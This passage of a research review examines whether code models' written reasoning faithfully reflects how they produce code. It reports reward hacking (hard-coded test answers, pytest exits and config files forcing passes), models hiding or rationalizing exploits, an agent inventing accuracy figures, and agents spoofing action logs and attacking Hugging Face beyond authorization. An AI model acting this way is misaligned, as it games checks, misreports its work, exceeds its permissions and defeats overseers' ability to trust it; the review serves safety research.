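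Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, separate the two jobs permanently. One model, the planner, writes the reasoning. A second model, the executor, reads the task and the reasoning and writes the code. Training changes only the planner, so any improvement must come through the text it writes. To reward reasoning that the executor can use, Han and colleagues calculate

uplift = success rate with the reasoning − success rate without it.

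If the executor passes the tests in 3 of 8 attempts without the reasoning and in 6 of 8 with it, the uplift is 0.375. They multiply the uplift by a score for reasoning quality, so that a planner gets little credit for sound reasoning that doesn't help, or for helpful text that makes no sense. To train the scoring model, they made flawed versions of good reasoning, with errors such as a wrong algorithm, a missing edge case or a loop that stops one step too early.

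When the planner and executor were both based on Qwen2.5-7B, the training raised the average score on four code benchmarks from 50.5 to 54.9 percent. Rewarding only correct code gave an average of 52.3 percent. The ranking was the same with two other models. Since nothing else had changed, the code depended to some extent on the reasoning.

This design also prevents the planner from writing one plan and implementing another, because its internal computation can affect the code only through the text. The executor can still implement something other than the plan, since it also sees the task. Jia and colleagues warn that reasoning can look sufficient even when a model takes its answer directly from the prompt. The uplift also measures how useful the text is to the executor, not how accurately it describes what led the planner to write it.

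Zhang and colleagues took failed programs whose reasoning contained a fault of its own, described the fault in detail, and had the model fix its reasoning and write new code. The new code passed in only 3.9 to 7.4 percent of cases on CoderEval, depending on the model, and in at most 2.8 percent on SWE-bench. Because the researchers judged the repair by whether the code passed, these low figures could mean that the models failed to fix the reasoning, or that they fixed it and the code went wrong anyway.

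Lanham and colleagues, working with multiple-choice questions, changed a single step in a model's own reasoning and left everything else as it was. None of the experiments described above does this. Code would suit such a test well. Suppose a model plans to compute a median by averaging the two middle values. A researcher could change this step to "return the lower of the two", have the model write 20 programs from each plan, and run them all on [4, 1, 3, 2]. Programs that follow the original plan would return 2.5, and programs that follow the altered one would return 2.

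If most of the results changed from 2.5 to 2, that would show that the code depends on that sentence. If they stayed at 2.5, the model might have ignored the plan, or it might have recognised the altered step as a mistake and corrected it. To tell these apart, the researcher could also try a change that the task allows, such as a different sorting method, which a model that uses its plan would have no reason to correct.

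## Coding experiments in which the model exploits the tests

To check whether reasoning omits a cause, researchers have to know the cause. With reward hacking, they can often find it in the program. The median function discussed earlier didn't show whether the tests had shaped it. Suppose instead that the prompt contains two tests, one expecting 2 for [3, 1, 2] and the other expecting 2.5 for [4, 1, 3, 2], and that the model writes this:

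```python
def median(xs):
    if xs == [3, 1, 2]:
        return 2
    if xs == [4, 1, 3, 2]:
        return 2.5
```

This lookup table stores the expected answer for each test instead of computing the median. It passes both tests and returns `None` for every other list. Suppose that, before writing it, the model reasoned that the function should sort the list and average the two middle values when the length is even. That is the right way to compute a median, but the program does neither. A reader can see, without access to the network, that the reasoning leaves out what determined the code.

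In a hint test, researchers infer the hint's influence from a changed answer, but some answers change by chance. A model is very unlikely to write the exact test inputs into a program by chance, so a single run is enough to show that the tests influenced the program. The verbalization rate is the share of such programs for which the model's reasoning mentions the exploit.

The table doesn't show why the model used the tests in this way. The model may have failed to find a real solution, or it may have treated passing the tests as the whole assignment. The method also works only for crude exploits. If a program leaves out the step for even lengths because no test requires it, the omission looks like an honest mistake, so the rates below may not apply to subtler exploits.

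### Faulty programs with visible tests

Jia and colleagues used this kind of exploit in an experiment where they trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to repair faulty programs from programming competitions. Each prompt contained a program and a set of tests. The model wrote its reasoning and then a new program, and its reward depended on whether the new program passed those tests. A second set of tests, which the model never saw, measured whether the repair was real.

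The pass rate on the visible tests soon approached 100 percent, while the rate on the hidden tests levelled off at about 32 percent. Lookup tables became more common over the same period. After ordinary training, the reasoning almost never mentioned them.

In one example, a program was supposed to check whether a small grid of symbols occurs inside a larger one, but it misread the small grid and stopped its loops too early. The prompt listed eight tests and told the model not to hard-code them. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly noted that the program didn't handle cases such as an empty list, and proposed sliding the small grid across the large one. The program it then wrote instead compared the input with the test inputs and returned the stored answers. The reasoning omitted this exploit and described an algorithm that the program didn't use.

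Jia and colleagues used a pattern-matching rule to check whether the reasoning before a lookup table also contained lookup code, and a language model to judge whether the reasoning revealed the shortcut. By both measures, ordinary training produced almost no disclosure. By the language model's judgments, the reasoning had been more open early in training.

A likely explanation is that the model didn't need its reasoning for this exploit. While it writes the program, its attention heads can copy the values directly from the tests in the prompt. The reward is the same whether or not those values also appear in the reasoning, so training does nothing to keep the reasoning connected to the program.

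### Training the code to depend on the reasoning

Jia and colleagues tried to create that connection. They kept the same reinforcement learning and rewards, and changed only how training adjusts the network's parameters after scoring the model's responses. They compared four such changes with ordinary training.

**Update Mask** blocks attention from the program to the prompt during the adjustment. For every position i in the program and every position j in the prompt, it sets the attention score to minus infinity:

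zᵢⱼ = −∞

The softmax function turns this score into a weight of zero. Information from the prompt can then reach the program only through the reasoning. In the median example, the network would have to predict the value 2.5 from reasoning that never mentions it. If training teaches the model to take its code from the reasoning, lookup tables will pass the tests more often when the reasoning contains the stored values, so the reward will favour reasoning that contains them. The model attends to the prompt as usual when it generates new responses, so the network works under different conditions in the two stages.

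**Gradient Mask** avoids this mismatch. It leaves the attention weights unchanged but stops the training signal from passing through the connections between program and prompt. Training therefore can't strengthen those connections directly, but the model can still use them.

**CoT Gradient** restricts which positions in the text can change the parameters. A linear layer of the network normally multiplies its input X by a matrix of parameters W and adds a constant b. Jia and colleagues split the multiplication in two:

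Y = (X ⊙ m)W + (X ⊙ (1 − m)) sg(W) + b

Here m is 1 at positions in the reasoning and 0 everywhere else, ⊙ multiplies each position's input by its value of m, and sg marks a copy of W that training treats as fixed. The two products add up to XW, so the layer's output doesn't change, but only positions in the reasoning contribute to adjustments of W. A program that passes the tests can still affect the parameters, because the network uses vectors from the reasoning when it writes the program. But training can't directly adjust how the network processes the prompt or the program.

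**FACT**, short for Faithfulness-Adversarial CoT Training, makes the prompt less reliable. It shifts the vectors that represent the prompt by

δ = ε · sign(∇L),

where L is the quantity that training tries to reduce and ∇L shows how L responds to small changes in those vectors. Each number in the vectors moves by a small amount ε, in whichever direction makes L worse. For the 4-billion-parameter model, ε was 0.05. The model then trains on the damaged prompt, which should make it rely more on the reasoning.

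CoT Gradient, Update Mask and FACT all made the reasoning mention the lookup table much more often. CoT Gradient was the most consistent and, according to the judge, came close to complete disclosure. Gradient Mask did no better than ordinary training, perhaps because the model could already copy from the prompt and nothing stopped it from continuing. Jia and colleagues found the same pattern in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3.

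None of these methods stopped the reward hacking. Under all of them, the models passed nearly all the visible tests and only about a third of the hidden ones. The methods don't directly help a developer who wants working repairs, but they give developers a better chance of learning from the reasoning how the model passed.

### What the more open reasoning contained

In the grid example, the models trained with the three successful methods also began their reasoning by discussing faults in the original program. Still in the reasoning, they wrote "Here is a corrected version", followed by the lookup table. They then gave much the same table as their answer.

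This reasoning is more faithful than the description of sliding one grid across the other, because it includes what the program does. But it presents the table as a correction and doesn't mention that the table would fail on other inputs or that the prompt had forbidden it. The pattern-matching rule counts such reasoning as full disclosure. The reasoning would be enough to alert a reviewer to the exploit, though a reviewer who had the program could already see the table in the code. Disclosure would be more useful for exploits that are hard to spot in the code, which Jia and colleagues leave to future work.

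A table in the reasoning might also be an extra copy that had no effect on the program. Jia and colleagues report that the three successful methods made the program less sensitive to small changes in the prompt than ordinary training did. They describe such measurements as diagnostics rather than definitive causal tests.

They made a more direct test only in a separate experiment on arithmetic, where the prompt contained a professor's guess at the answer. They changed the guess either in the prompt or in the reasoning, measured how far each change shifted the model's answer, and calculated

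(shift from reasoning − shift from prompt) / (shift from reasoning + shift from prompt).

If changing the guess in the reasoning shifts the answer by 3 units and changing it in the prompt shifts it by 1, the result is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. A negative result means the prompt had more influence. The result became increasingly negative during ordinary training but stayed near or above zero with CoT Gradient, Update Mask and Gradient Mask. So in arithmetic, these methods did more than add a mention of the guess to the reasoning.

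The same test would be easy to run on code repair. A researcher could change one stored answer in the reasoning, say from 2.5 to 9, and see whether the program then returned 9.

In another experiment outside programming, Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics without hints and added wrong hints afterwards. The model followed no fewer hints after CoT Gradient than after ordinary training. But when it followed one, about 90 percent of its reasoning at least implicitly reflected the hint, whereas disclosure declined during ordinary training. The benefit can therefore extend to a shortcut that was absent from training, at least when the shortcut is a number in the prompt.

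### Exploits of the testing software

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied exploits that don't require the expected answers. Their models wrote Python programs, and pytest, a common testing tool, ran them in the same process as the tests. This lets the code interfere with the testing. It can end the process early with a signal that means success, return an object that counts as equal to anything, or add a configuration file that makes pytest report failed tests as passed.

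Hu and colleagues counted a program as a confirmed exploit only if it met three conditions:

- A detector found one of these techniques in the code.
- The program passed under pytest.
- It failed a stricter check that ran the function separately and compared its results with the expected ones.

The first condition isn't enough on its own because the suspicious code may never run, or the program may solve the problem anyway. The other two aren't enough without it because the stricter check can fail a program for an unrelated reason. When a program meets all three, that is good evidence that it passed because of the exploit. But the conditions don't detect lookup tables, because the stricter check used the same test inputs, and some of the Qwen models did hard-code answers to those inputs.

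The researchers trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on competition problems. The prompt described the exploits and, depending on the training run, encouraged, permitted or discouraged them, or added no judgement. In another experiment, the prompt didn't mention exploits. The models had learned about them earlier in training, from some 47,000 synthetic documents that also described such behaviour as misaligned.

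Claude Opus 4.8 then read the reasoning for each confirmed exploit and judged whether the model acknowledged the technique, hid it, or disguised it as something legitimate. These are the percentages of confirmed exploits that the models acknowledged:

| What the prompt contained | Larger Qwen2.5-Coder (14B) | Smaller Qwen2.5-Coder (7B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Gemma 3 (12B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request to exploit the tests | 98.0 | 98.7 | 91.0 | 99.3 |
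| A statement that only passing matters | 99.0 | 98.6 | 97.7 | 99.9 |
| A description of the exploits without a judgement | 2.0 | 97.7 | 20.3 | 100.0 |
| An instruction not to use them | 0.7 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 88.6 |
| A warning that only dangerously misaligned AIs use them | 1.0 | 1.7 | 59.3 | 89.9 |
| No mention of exploits (learned from documents) | 69.9 | 69.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The instruction and the warning delayed the exploits and made them somewhat less common, but didn't prevent them. They also almost stopped the two Qwen models from acknowledging the exploits. If a developer forbids an exploit, the model may therefore still use it but no longer mention it.

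The labels depend partly on the judge. Claude found hidden or disguised techniques in 30.1 percent of 491 exploits by the larger Qwen model in the experiment with documents, while two other language models found them in about 35 percent. A person who labelled 150 of these exploits found them in 24 percent. These differences are small compared with the contrasts in the table.

The smaller Qwen model often disguised its exploits. After training with the warning about misaligned AIs, it described 61.2 percent of them as legitimate or as a way of preventing reward hacking. Hu and colleagues tested whether the model had forgotten what the techniques were by giving it multiple-choice questions, and it still identified the techniques as reward hacks. But when they asked about a technique that the model itself was considering, it was more likely to answer that the technique prevented reward hacking.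 Training with the warning strengthened this tendency.

Hu and colleagues call this rationalization. The justification is certainly false as a statement about the code, but it is harder to tell whether it is also false as an account of what produced the code. If the model wrote the exploit partly because it had classified the technique as a safeguard, the reasoning would be a true report of a mistaken step. Answers to separate questions can't show whether the classification contributed to the exploit. Researchers would have to remove the justification from the reasoning and see whether the exploit disappeared.

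### Why some models mention the exploit and others don't

The instructions explain part of the difference, since all four models were open about exploits that the prompt requested or permitted. In the grid example from Jia and colleagues, the prompt forbade lookup tables, which may have discouraged the model from mentioning one. But the models trained with CoT Gradient, Update Mask and FACT received the same prompt and wrote the table in their reasoning, so training can outweigh the instruction.

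The amount of written planning an exploit needs may also affect whether a model acknowledges it, as METR's view of reasoning as a scratchpad suggests. Ending the process early takes one line of code, while a configuration file that changes test reports takes more work. The larger Qwen model's results fit this idea. When the prompt described the exploits without a judgement, the model mostly used the one-line exit and acknowledged 2 percent of its exploits. After learning from documents, it mostly used configuration files and acknowledged 69.9 percent. The results for Llama and Gemma also fit, since after learning from documents both mostly used the exit and acknowledged almost none of their exploits.

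A need for written steps may make disclosure more likely, but models also disclose exploits that don't require any. The smaller Qwen model, which also used the exit after learning from documents, acknowledged 69.8 percent of its exploits. The models disclosed nearly all their exploits when the prompt asked for exploits, even though a one-line exploit needs no more planning when someone has requested it.

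Whether the model acknowledges its exploits also depends on how it learned about them. Gemma acknowledged at least 88.6 percent of its exploits when the prompt described them and none when it had learned about them from documents. When the prompt contains a description, the model may repeat some of it while reasoning. However, the two versions of Gemma also differed in their earlier training, which may explain part of the gap.

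Some omissions may have a more ordinary cause than a tendency to conceal. Hu and colleagues told the models to keep their reasoning brief, and the reward covered only the reasoning's format and whether the program passed. A model that writes two sentences about a competition problem has little space to describe a line that ends the test process. The omission still misleads anyone who relies on the reasoning.

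Training that targets the reasoning itself can also change what models disclose. Hu and colleagues cite work by Turpin and colleagues in which models trained to mention influences on their answers did so more often. Baker and colleagues (2025) and Hadida and colleagues (2026) found that training against the reasoning text can make it less truthful.

### Reasoning by agents that use tools

An agent is a model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a command, and reads the result. Agents often produce files or reports as well as code, so researchers need a log of their actions to know how they passed a check. In one experiment in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain records from a large file. It found a second file that contained the answers, which the task description didn't mention, and copied them. The result was correct, and only the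 log showed how o3 had obtained it.

Thaman tested 13 models on tasks of this kind, such as processing data and making programs faster. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In 72 percent of reward hacking cases, the model gave an explicit rationale in its reasoning. Each model attempted only 40 separate tasks and 35 sequences of tasks, so these percentages come from a modest number of exploits.

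A model's reasoning can reveal that it took a shortcut but give a doubtful reason for doing so. In one task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a statistical model and report its accuracy. It read the script that would check its submission, worked out that the script never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures. In its reasoning, it described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". Thaman's runs had a 15-minute limit, but by his description the prompts contained only the problem, the input file locations and the required output. If so, the model had no evident basis for citing time constraints.

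Justifications can also become more convincing as agents pass code to one another. In some of their experiments, Hu and colleagues gave each new agent programs that the previous agent had written. On tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro often failed to solve honestly, the justifications in its programs for ending the test process early became more frequent and more persuasive along the chain, although ending the process early still only bypassed the tests.

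METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a much larger case. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent had to use a specified weakness in a program to obtain a secret piece of text, but many of the tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and looked for ways to cheat, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents wrote and ran a lot of code, but they were not doing ordinary programming work.

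METR, working with a researcher from Redwood Research, examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and unedited reasoning. The reasoning was often explicit about cheating, and some of it described conduct that the agents recognised as outside their task. One agent considered making a false record of its own work: "Could create [a transcript log] ourselves with sanitized fake trajectory." Another noted that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (HF is Hugging Face).

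In some cases, the reasoning was more accurate than the record of actions. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read this record, so they developed a way to make it show one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 of the records, about 7 percent, contained such false entries. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the record showed "SPOOFTEST". In its reasoning, the agent stated that the deception had worked. An investigator needed the reasoning to interpret the actions here, whereas researchers in the code-repair experiment could check the reasoning against the program.

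The agents were less honest in some of the text they wrote for others. One uploaded a malicious configuration file to Hugging Face with a note describing it as a "standalone metadata test". This note is also a self-explanation of code, but its readers are outsiders who might block the change. METR found only a few examples of agents trying to mislead people in this way.

METR also searched for signs that agents were manipulating their reasoning to fool the scorer, and found none. It isn't sure why, but suggests that because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, the agents may have learned to ignore the possibility that a scorer would read theirs.

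This finding is weaker than it sounds, because the search looked for agents that reasoned about manipulating their chains of thought and would have missed an agent that left something out without mentioning the decision. The records were also too long for people to read in full, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that accounted for about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. An earlier search for deception had missed the false entries.

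The agents' stated motives are harder to verify than their actions. GPT-5.6 Sol examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. It found that 97 were interested in learning about or reaching the scorer, and 89 in finding solutions or earlier attempts at the tasks. Many gave several reasons, and they often had no clear idea how the attack would help them. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

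Researchers could test whether the other agents' example made a difference by restarting an agent from the same point without the messages and seeing whether it still joined. METR couldn't run this test on the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use.

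## Comparisons of written reasoning with internal activity

A program can show that a model copied the expected answers from the tests, and a log can show which commands an agent ran, but neither shows the steps inside the network. To check a claim about those steps, researchers have to compare the model's words with its internal activity. They have done this for some short problems in arithmetic and logic, but hardly at all for code.

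### How researchers look inside a model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, using attribution graphs, which map how internal features lead to an output. A single neuron in such a model usually has many unrelated functions, so they trained a replacement model that imitates the feed-forward steps with 30 million features, few of them active at once. For each prompt, they copied the original model's attention weights and added error terms, which nobody can interpret, to correct any remaining difference between the two models. They then calculated how much the features contributed to one another, dropped the minor contributions and grouped related features by hand.

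The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and the researchers test it by changing that model's internal values. When Claude was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered Austin, and the graph included features for Texas as an intermediate step. When the researchers suppressed those features and activated features for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

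A probe is a simpler tool: a small classifier trained on the network's internal vectors to predict some property, such as whether a program will pass its tests. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain information related to that property, but the model may never use it. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that probes and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random, untrained parameters. A convincing result therefore needs a control, such as the same analysis of an untrained network.

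Other tools turn internal vectors into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe and improve the Jacobian lens, which lists concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. Natural language autoencoders produce whole sentences. Anyone who reads these sentences as explanations assumes that they correctly describe what a vector does in the network.

With any of these tools, internal activity can contradict a model's written reasoning only if the model makes a specific claim. Suppose a prompt gives a 30-second time limit in its description and again in a test, and the model writes that it took the number from the description. The activity would contradict this if suppressing the features for the test changed the number in the code and suppressing those for the description did not. Failing to find the description's features in a graph would be much weaker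 evidence, because graphs leave out so much. If the model doesn't mention an internal step, its account is incomplete, but the step contradicts the account only if the model claims the account is complete.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The best-known contradiction comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel pathways. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the last digits, and its features act like a memorised table in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

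The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. They also traced how Claude produced the answer 95 in this longer conversation, and found the same pathways.

Part of the reply is close to the truth, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9, but the reply conflicts with the graph over the tens digit. In the schoolbook method this digit depends on the carried 1, whereas in the graph it comes from the rough estimate. The model's mistakes might not reveal the difference. If the estimate were 89 instead of 92, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85, which is also what a pupil gets by forgetting to carry. The explanation therefore has fidelity to behaviour on such sums without fidelity to computation, like the story about adding the numbers from 1 to n one at a time.

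The evidence for the last-digit pathway is good. The same features were active when Claude predicted the year in a journal citation, where it apparently had to add a volume number to the year before the journal's founding. Replacing the features for 6 and 9 with features for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. The evidence that Claude did no carrying is weaker, because it comes from an incomplete graph.

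Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to add and learned to explain addition separately, and its explanations imitate those in its training data. Something similar could be true of explanations of code, since the training data contain many human accounts of why a program is written as it is. But Claude gave this explanation after its answer, so the case is a reason to doubt explanations requested afterwards and shows little about chains of thought.

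The paper's closest example to programming is the line `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==`, which Claude correctly completed with 27. Features for 4 + 5 pushed towards the answer 9, while features for the type of expression led the model to use 9 as an intermediate result. The researchers didn't report asking Claude to explain its answer.

### Traced cases of faithful and unfaithful reasoning

Lindsey and colleagues also traced three chains of thought. In one, Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that it did get its answer from the square root of 64. In the other two, it had to find cos(23423), which it can't calculate directly.

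In one attempt at the cosine, Claude wrote that it was using a calculator. It had no calculator, so this claim was false regardless of what the graph showed. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation in the graph and concluded that Claude was guessing, though they acknowledge that it could have done some work that the graph missed.

In the other attempt, the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the final answer was 4, and the last step of the problem was to multiply the cosine by 5. Claude gave the cosine as 0.8. The graph showed that it had divided 4 by 5 to find the value that would lead to the user's answer. (The true cosine is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians.) Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for the division moved the answer away from 0.8. This is a much stronger contradiction than the missing calculation, because the researchers found a different computation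 from the one in the text and confirmed that it influenced the text.

The researchers also varied the user's suggested answer. The reasoning about the cosine always ended at the new suggestion, while the reasoning about the square root kept arriving at 8 for the root of 64. This behavioural test would have exposed the dependence on the hint without any graph. The graph also showed how the model used the hint, but not why the model attended to it, because the method takes the attention weights as given. The researchers also knew roughly what they were looking for, which an auditor of real code often wouldn't.

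A model could likewise work backwards from a test's expected value and then describe the resulting constant as part of a general algorithm. The same method could in principle detect this, but these three cases can't show how often it happens.

### Whether later steps matter less

A chain might be faithful in some places and not in others. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this step by step. They replaced a correct step with a false one, such as 15 × 2 = 32 instead of 30, deleted everything after it, and measured how far the model's confidence fell:

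drop = (margin with the correct chain − margin with the altered chain) / |margin with the correct chain| × 100

The margin is the right answer's score minus the highest score of any wrong answer, divided by a constant that makes margins comparable across models. If it falls from 4 to 1, the drop is 75 percent. A negative drop means the model's confidence in the right answer rose after the change.

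They used 100 examples each of arithmetic word problems, logic puzzles and exercises in matching brackets. One of the models, DeepSeek-Coder, was built for programming, but none of the tasks involved writing code. The table gives the average drop and the step at which the drop was largest:

| Model | Arithmetic (8 steps) | Logic (16 steps) | Brackets (12 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7%, step 6 | 20.6%, step 16 | 3.0%, step 11 |
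| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 96.1%, step 5 | 84.3%, step 16 | 9.5%, step 11 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 61.5%, step 6 | −52.5%, step 11 | 12.5%, step 9 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that the influence of the steps peaks 70 to 85 percent of the way through a chain, and that later steps contribute little or do harm. The table only partly supports this. On the logic puzzles, influence peaked at the final step for Llama and DeepSeek-Coder, so there was no later decline. Where the peak came earlier, the steps after it necessarily had less influence, so only the size of the decline is informative.

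Deleting the later steps also makes the results hard to interpret. A large drop may be due to the missing steps rather than the false one, and a small drop may mean that the earlier steps were enough, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment is better evidence that dependence on the chain varies between models and tasks. Gemma solved 99 percent of the logic puzzles, but its confidence in the right answers rose when the researchers damaged its reasoning.

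Ye and colleagues also trained probes on the internal vectors. In the bracket exercises, a probe recovered the number of open brackets from Gemma's vectors with 82 percent accuracy, although Gemma solved none of the exercises. They infer that Gemma had the relevant information but failed to use it. But the written steps stated the number of open brackets, and the probe used the vectors from the end of each step, so it may only have detected a number that had just appeared in the text. The number also isn't enough to solve the exercise, because with two brackets open, the next closing bracket could be square or curly.

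Chen, Plaat and van Stein took features that were active when a model solved maths problems with a chain of thought and inserted them into a run without one. This made the right answer more probable in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million. So written reasoning can produce internal activity that helps the larger model, but the result doesn't establish that this activity matches what the sentences describe.

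### Descriptions that identify an internal state

Making an attribution graph takes a lot of human work for each prompt. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid most of it. They consist of two modified copies of the model under study. A verbalizer receives one of the model's internal vectors and describes it in English, and a reconstructor tries to recover the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate recovery, which they measure as

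1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h is the original vector, ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average vector. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Autoencoders for three Claude models scored about 0.6 to 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this score measures the wrong thing. Suppose a description says that a vector is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it represents the model deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough to reconstruct the vector. If someone replaced the claim about bad news with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only if the new wording changed the reconstructed vector, whether or not the new claim was true. In the Dallas example, "the Lone Star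 State" might identify the Texas vector as well as "the state where Dallas is", but only the latter hints at how the model got to Austin.

An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supports this. They removed individual claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims worsened it more than removing false ones, but false claims related to the text helped more than unrelated false ones, so a description can score better for being nearly right. All these claims were about the input text, so the experiment didn't test claims about what the model was doing with it. The rate of invented details stayed flat during training.

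Šekrst and Geld are right that a good reconstruction can't establish fidelity to the model's computation. But intervention, which they prefer, is less decisive than they suggest. They write that an intervention would have immediately distinguished between the descriptions of the "sorry" vector. They also observe that changing a model's internal state in line with a description of its "belief" would have the same effect if the state represented an instruction instead. An intervention can therefore show that a state affects the output without showing which description of the state is correct.

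Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies in other ways. In one, a model ignored the output of a rigged tool and repeated its earlier answer. The descriptions indicated that it was relying on that answer, and attribution graphs confirmed this. In another, they edited a description so that a planned rhyme became "mouse" instead of "rabbit". They then made the corresponding change to the vector, and the model ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. They recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and verifying them separately.

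Šekrst and Geld object that separate verification is missing where people need it most, such as when a model has a hidden goal. Verification is easier for code than in most cases. If a description indicated that a model was about to store the expected test answers, anyone could check the program for a lookup table. A claim about why the model did so would still need other evidence.

### Internal signals of correct code

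Most studies of the internal activity of code models look for signs that a program is correct. In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) gave four models pairs of correct and incorrect programs for the same task and compared the models' internal vectors. They used the differences to find a direction, the pattern of change in the vectors that best separated correct from incorrect code, and scored new programs with it.

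This score identified correct programs better than the models' own confidence ratings, which ranged from "very low" to "very high". In one task, a function had to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list. CodeLlama 7B assigned a higher probability to a program that used the odd positions than to a correct one, and its stated confidence was no higher for the correct one. Using the internal score to choose among several programs raised the success rate on HumanEval by 21.3 percent in relative terms. The gain on BigCodeBench was 51.1 percent, but choosing at random already gave a gain of 32.5 percent, so the internal signal wasn't needed for much of the improvement.

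This is a rare comparison of what a code model writes with its internal activity, but the model wrote confidence ratings rather than reasons. The gap also doesn't show that the model misreported a judgement it had made. The researchers found the direction by using programs whose correctness they already knew, so they may have extracted information that the model had never used.

The signal may also partly reflect how hard the task is, rather than whether the code is correct. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that a probe can predict success from the prompt's last vector, before the model writes any code. Prompt length alone also predicts success better than chance. One way to control for difficulty is to compare programs that are identical except for a single inserted fault, as *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation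 of Code Correctness* (2026) does.

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for individual features in Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, as it solved MBPP problems. One feature predicted faulty programs with an F1 of 0.821, and they suggest using it as an alarm. Their percentages fit a test set of 272 faulty and 116 correct programs. If so, an alarm that flagged every program would have scored 0.824, and the feature came close to doing that. It flagged about 381 of the 388 programs, including 113 correct ones. Another of their measures was only about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

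The interventions are more convincing evidence that some features affect the generated code. Strengthening a feature associated with correct code fixed 4.04 percent of faulty programs but broke 14.66 percent of correct ones. Removing the feature's direction from the network broke 83.6 percent of correct programs, compared with 19.0 percent for an unrelated feature. After this removal, the model often wrote only comments or nothing at all, so the feature may be necessary for writing any code.

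Strengthening that feature also raised the share of attention on the tests in the prompt by 14.6 percentage points. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that successful code depends on attending to the tests more than to the description. However, the measurement covers only one layer at one position, and a change in attention weights doesn't establish that the visible tests influenced the code.

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) built an attribution graph for each line of code in Python, Java and C++. It summarised each graph with statistics, such as the number of active features and the influence of the error terms, and trained a classifier on them to predict whether the line was correct. The classifier did better than methods that used only the output or simpler internal measurements, and intervening on parts of the graphs corrected some faulty code. However, GPT-4o labelled the lines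 as correct or incorrect, so the classifier may have learned some of GPT-4o's mistakes. The statistics also describe the shape of the computation without identifying its steps, so they can't be used to check a model's statement that, for example, it sorted a list to find the median.

None of these studies compares a model's internal activity with the reasons it gave for its code. The contradictions that Lindsey and colleagues found in arithmetic have therefore not been shown to occur in programming.

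### The demand for a complete account

A fully faithful explanation of a model's computation would have to match every internal step. Anthropic's interpretability team long pursued that kind of understanding. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported in December that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that the team now favours work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). These decisions about priorities don't prove that a complete account is impossible, but they come from two of the groups best placed to produce one.

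Anyone who accepts only complete explanations would currently have to reject every explanation of a generated program, including those from interpretability tools. Explaining a 60-token function would take at least 60 attribution graphs, one per token, and each would still contain error terms and unexplained attention weights.

If fidelity comes in degrees, a programmer can ask for much less than an explanation of the whole network. To learn whether a value in a test determined a constant in the code, a researcher could suppress the features for that value and check whether the constant changed. Even this would require access to the model's internal activations, which users of most commercial models don't have.

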